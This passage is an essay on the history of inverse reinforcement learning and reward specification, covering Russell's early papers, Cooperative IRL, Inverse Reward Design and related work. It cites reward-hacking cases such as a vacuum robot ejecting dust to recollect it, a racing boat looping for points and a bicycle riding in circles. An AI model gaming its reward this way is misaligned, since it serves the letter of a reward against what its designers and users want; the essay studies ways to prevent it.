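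This last reading fits the earliest work particularly well, because that work began with behaviour that nobody had designed. Russell's 1998 abstract, *Learning agents for uncertain environments*, cites an economist's study of the demand for labour, a neural-network model of how animals escape and imitate, and a paper on conditioning robots as psychologists condition animals. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* still gave equal weight to the study of natural systems and apprenticeship learning. As later examples of research on natural behaviour, Arora and Doshi cite Baker and Ullman, whose groups inferred what a person was trying to do by solving a planning problem in reverse.

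The time-saving reading doesn't fully explain the 2004 paper, though. In it, two engineers say they cannot confidently write a reward. That is a limit on what they know, and more time might not remove it. The trade-off reading fits the paper best because it accounts for both that statement and the silence about loopholes. On any of the readings, "concede" is slightly misleading, because people concede a point when someone presses it against them, and the early papers do not engage with anyone who blamed loopholes on designers.

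### Can a designer's mistake also be a research problem?

A loophole can be the designer's fault and still be a research problem. A programmer who leaves a security hole in a program is responsible for it, but researchers still build programming languages and checking tools that make such holes rarer, and nobody takes their work as proof that the programmer did nothing wrong. The designer-error view conflicts with research only if it is taken to mean that blaming the designer leaves nothing to study.

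Russell's publications show both attitudes. He co-wrote the 1995 footnote that warns people about the measures they set, the 1999 theorem that gives designers a test, and the 2000 paper on inferring the reward from an expert's behavior. The 2010 edition of his textbook with Norvig still advises designers to base the measure on what they actually want, so he evidently thought the advice was useful even when a machine could learn a reward.

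Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked with Russell at Berkeley, explicitly made a similar argument in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). He said that current methods put "a lot of burden on the designers" to understand the consequences of the incentives they write, and that many engineers had made mistakes. He attributed the mistakes to the engineers and saw how often they occurred as a reason to change the method.

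The same article reports that Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher who studies how robots and people interact, often got stuck behind self-driving cars that had stopped in the street. A car might have stopped for a plastic bag blowing in the wind because its programmers had told it to avoid moving objects. Blaming the programmers may be fair, but someone would still need a way to find the other objects that the rule treats wrongly.

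### What Russell said later

Russell has described several times how he came to see inverse reinforcement learning as a way to give machines the right aims. He gave these accounts long after the early papers, when he was arguing publicly for a new approach to AI, so they are hindsight. They are useful partly because he does not exaggerate how far-sighted the early work was.

Stuart Russell told Quanta Magazine that the idea came in two parts. In 2014 he was on the Paris metro, on his way to a choir rehearsal, when it struck him that the purpose of AI was in some sense "the aggregate quality of human experience". That left the question of how a machine could know what would improve it. A few months later he discussed inverse reinforcement learning with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a meeting in the German foreign ministry, where, he said, "the two things came together".

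If Russell's memory is right, he had known about the method for about 16 years before he connected it to the question of what machines should aim for. This counts against the generous reading of the early papers but does not refute that reading, because his thought on the metro concerned the purpose of AI in general. He could have seen years earlier that inferring a reward might stop a bicycle from riding in circles, and not thought the insight worth recounting.

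Russell's writing from the time agrees with the date. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, November 2014) describes a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. For example, if the highway car's reward covers only speed and short gaps, and braking later gains a little speed, the car will brake as late and as hard as it can. Russell compared this to stories about genies in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The 1995 footnote about the vacuum robot contains nearly the same wording. He had therefore worried about badly stated objectives long before 2014, but his proposal to address them with inverse reinforcement learning was new.

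In a March 2015 interview, published in Quanta Magazine as *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Stuart Russell said that inverse reinforcement learning was "one answer" to how machines could come to share human values, and that he was working on the question at the time. In his example, a domestic robot might see its owner get out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine and then seem happy, and conclude that people value coffee in the morning. An essay on Edge likewise calls the method "one possibility" for giving household robots and self-driving cars a good part of the human value system.

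One of Russell's examples in the 2015 interview involves both a trade-off and an omission. He imagines a household robot that finds the children hungry and the fridge empty, and puts the cat in the oven. He presents this as a badly made trade-off, but he also says that such a machine is missing "some chunk of what's obvious to humans". A robot that considers the cat only as food lacks a feature, and changing the weights on its existing features would not help. Russell could evidently use "trade-off" to mean more than weights. Abbeel and Ng may have used the word as loosely in 2004, but their algorithm depends on a strict distinction between features and weights, and it learns only the weights.

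Russell's concern about the consequences of AI also predates inverse reinforcement learning. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls noticing that the field had given little or no thought to what would happen if it succeeded. The first edition of his textbook had a section on the subject. But this does not establish that the concern and the method were connected early on. Even in the 2019 book, one of his illustrations of the method comes from the study of animals and describes a cricket walking over different kinds of ground, according to the summary in *Can we align AI by having it learn human preferences*.

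Russell predicted in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* that within a few years everyone would claim to have "always thought" that machines should not have fixed objectives. The 2004 paper does not support such a claim. Its algorithm changes the weights from round to round, but each policy it returns is the best one for a fixed set of weights, and a car that follows such a policy makes no allowance for uncertainty about them.

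### Teaching a machine that does not know the reward

Russell and Abbeel returned to the early papers in 2016, when they wrote *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan. It cites the papers of 1998, 2000 and 2004 as "certainly relevant" to value alignment, the problem of making a machine's objectives match those of the people around it. This means that the early work was useful for the problem, but not necessarily that anyone had designed it for that purpose.

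They then point out two flaws in using the method as it stood. A robot that copied a person's reward function would want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. Defining the robot's objective as her reward easily fixes this. The second flaw is harder to fix, because the method assumes that the person behaves as an expert would if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it, since a good teacher would also show where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

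Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead propose a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn. They prove that the best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the players do not need to track the full history of the game.

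In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each, and the robot then works alone. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, and the robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. If she considers only the value of the items she makes herself, she makes two paperclips. From this the robot learns only that she values a paperclip more than a staple. If the two values add up to 1 and the robot began by treating every division between them as equally likely, its average estimate for a paperclip is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips.

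| The person makes | Value of her items | The robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She does better to make one of each, giving up 0.04, as long as the robot understands that she is teaching it. It can then infer that she values the two about equally. The early method assumes that she would never make one of each. Although this example is about a trade-off, the same reasoning would apply to a driver who deliberately demonstrates how to get off the pavement, where an expert would never drive.

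A robot that is unsure of the reward also has a reason to accept correction. In a later game described in Quanta Magazine, a robot considers booking an expensive hotel room. It estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to its owner, with an average of +10. If the robot asks first, she will refuse whenever the value is negative. If every value in the range is equally likely, there is a 60% chance that the value is positive, with an average of 30 in that case, so asking is worth 18 on average, compared with 10 for booking without asking. A robot that was certain of a faulty reward would see no benefit in asking.

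The 2016 paper comes close to the designer-error view when it compares robots with employees. An employer's incentives can go wrong because employees have desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a machine, by contrast, is misaligned only because of what it has not been told, and that people could program in the correct reward if they could characterise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a research programme to deal with the difficulty of specifying that reward.

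### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) is more explicit about loopholes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, again including Russell and Abbeel, two of the three early authors, give two examples of reward hacking: the vacuum robot that ejects dust to collect it again, and a boat in a racing game that loops in place to collect points. They ask how to reduce the harm without requiring designers to "anticipate and penalize all possible misbehavior in advance". In asking this, they make explicit the claim that the 2004 paper had left unstated.

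They propose that a machine should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the one she meant. They assume that she tested her reward in some training environment and chose one that produced good behaviour there. In symbols:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β E[ w\* · φ(ξ) ] )

Here w̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote, w\* is the list she meant, and M̃ is the training environment. φ(ξ) is the total of each feature over a run ξ, and the average is over the runs of a robot that follows w̃ in training. The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Under the formula, she is likely to write weights that lead to good results as measured by w\*. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w\*, given the weights she wrote.

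One of their approximations connects the method to the early papers by treating a hand-written reward as another kind of demonstration. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, pretends that it has seen an expert behave that way β times, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on the result.

One test of reward hacking uses a robot with two sensors. In training, both sensors identify the target correctly, so a reward based on either would produce the same behaviour. Later the robot meets lava, which one sensor reads as the target and the other reads as grass. Suppose reaching the target is worth 1, grass is worth 0, and the extra distance to the real target subtracts 0.2.

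| Reward the designer may have meant | Nearby lava | Real target |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the sensor that reports grass | 0 | 0.8 |
| Based on the sensor that reports the target | 1 | 0.8 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.8 |

If the designer happened to write the reward in the second row, a robot that takes it literally drives into the lava. A robot that treats the first row as equally likely to be what she meant, and plans for the worst case, goes where both sensors agree.

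In simulation, the robots using this method entered lava less often than the literal ones. They kept this advantage when the designer had forgotten that lava might exist, provided that her reward used the raw sensor readings. All the methods did worse when a program first sorted the terrain into known types. The literal robots did worse because the program was fairly likely to classify some of the lava as the target. The robots using the new method faced a harder inference, because they had to explain behaviour planned on the sorted terrain with a reward that was a weighted sum of the raw readings. The researchers supplied the faulty rewards themselves, choosing them at random in the simpler tests, so the results do not show how well the formula describes real designers' mistakes. Planning for the worst case also has a drawback, because the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including, in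 the researchers' example, a giant pot of gold.

The method is also unsuited to loopholes that can already be exploited during training. The simulated bicycle rode in circles in its first experiments. A machine that took its training behaviour as evidence of what the designers wanted would infer that they wanted it to circle. The designers would have to notice the problem and change the reward, as they did in 1998.

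### Other responses within reinforcement learning

A different line of work started from the learner's limits. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), distinguished the designer's goal, which they called fitness, from the reward the agent receives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that when an agent's abilities are limited, the best reward to give it may differ from the designer's own measure of success. Suppose a car can plan only three steps ahead and its exit is five steps away. If only arrival earns a reward, every plan it can consider scores zero. A designer who cares only about arrival might still do better to reward progress toward the exit.

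In this approach, a designer judges a reward by the fitness of the behaviour it produces. A reward that makes the car circle forever gets a low fitness and loses to another candidate, regardless of who was to blame for it. But someone has to write the fitness measure, and a loophole in it would survive the search. The approach is a notable change for Barto, whose 1998 textbook with Sutton advised designers to reward only what they wanted the agent to achieve.

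Singh later worked on inferred rewards as well. In a 2017 paper, Amin, Jiang and Singh call inverse reinforcement learning "one interesting answer" to the question of how to set an agent's goals. Their agent carries out a series of tasks for a person, who demonstrates what she wanted each time it surprises her by doing worse than she would have done. The aim is to keep these surprises few. This is closer to how people find loopholes in practice, one at a time and after the fact, although the first surprise could be harmful.

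In the second edition of their textbook, published in 2018, Sutton and Barto warn that agents can find unexpected ways to obtain reward, some of them dangerous. They describe this as a long-standing challenge for any method based on optimisation, and acknowledge that designers often choose reward signals by informal trial and error. They mention inverse reinforcement learning in the same section, but as an option for someone who does not know what the rewards should be and can watch an expert. Abbeel and Ng had given much the same reason for using it in 2004.
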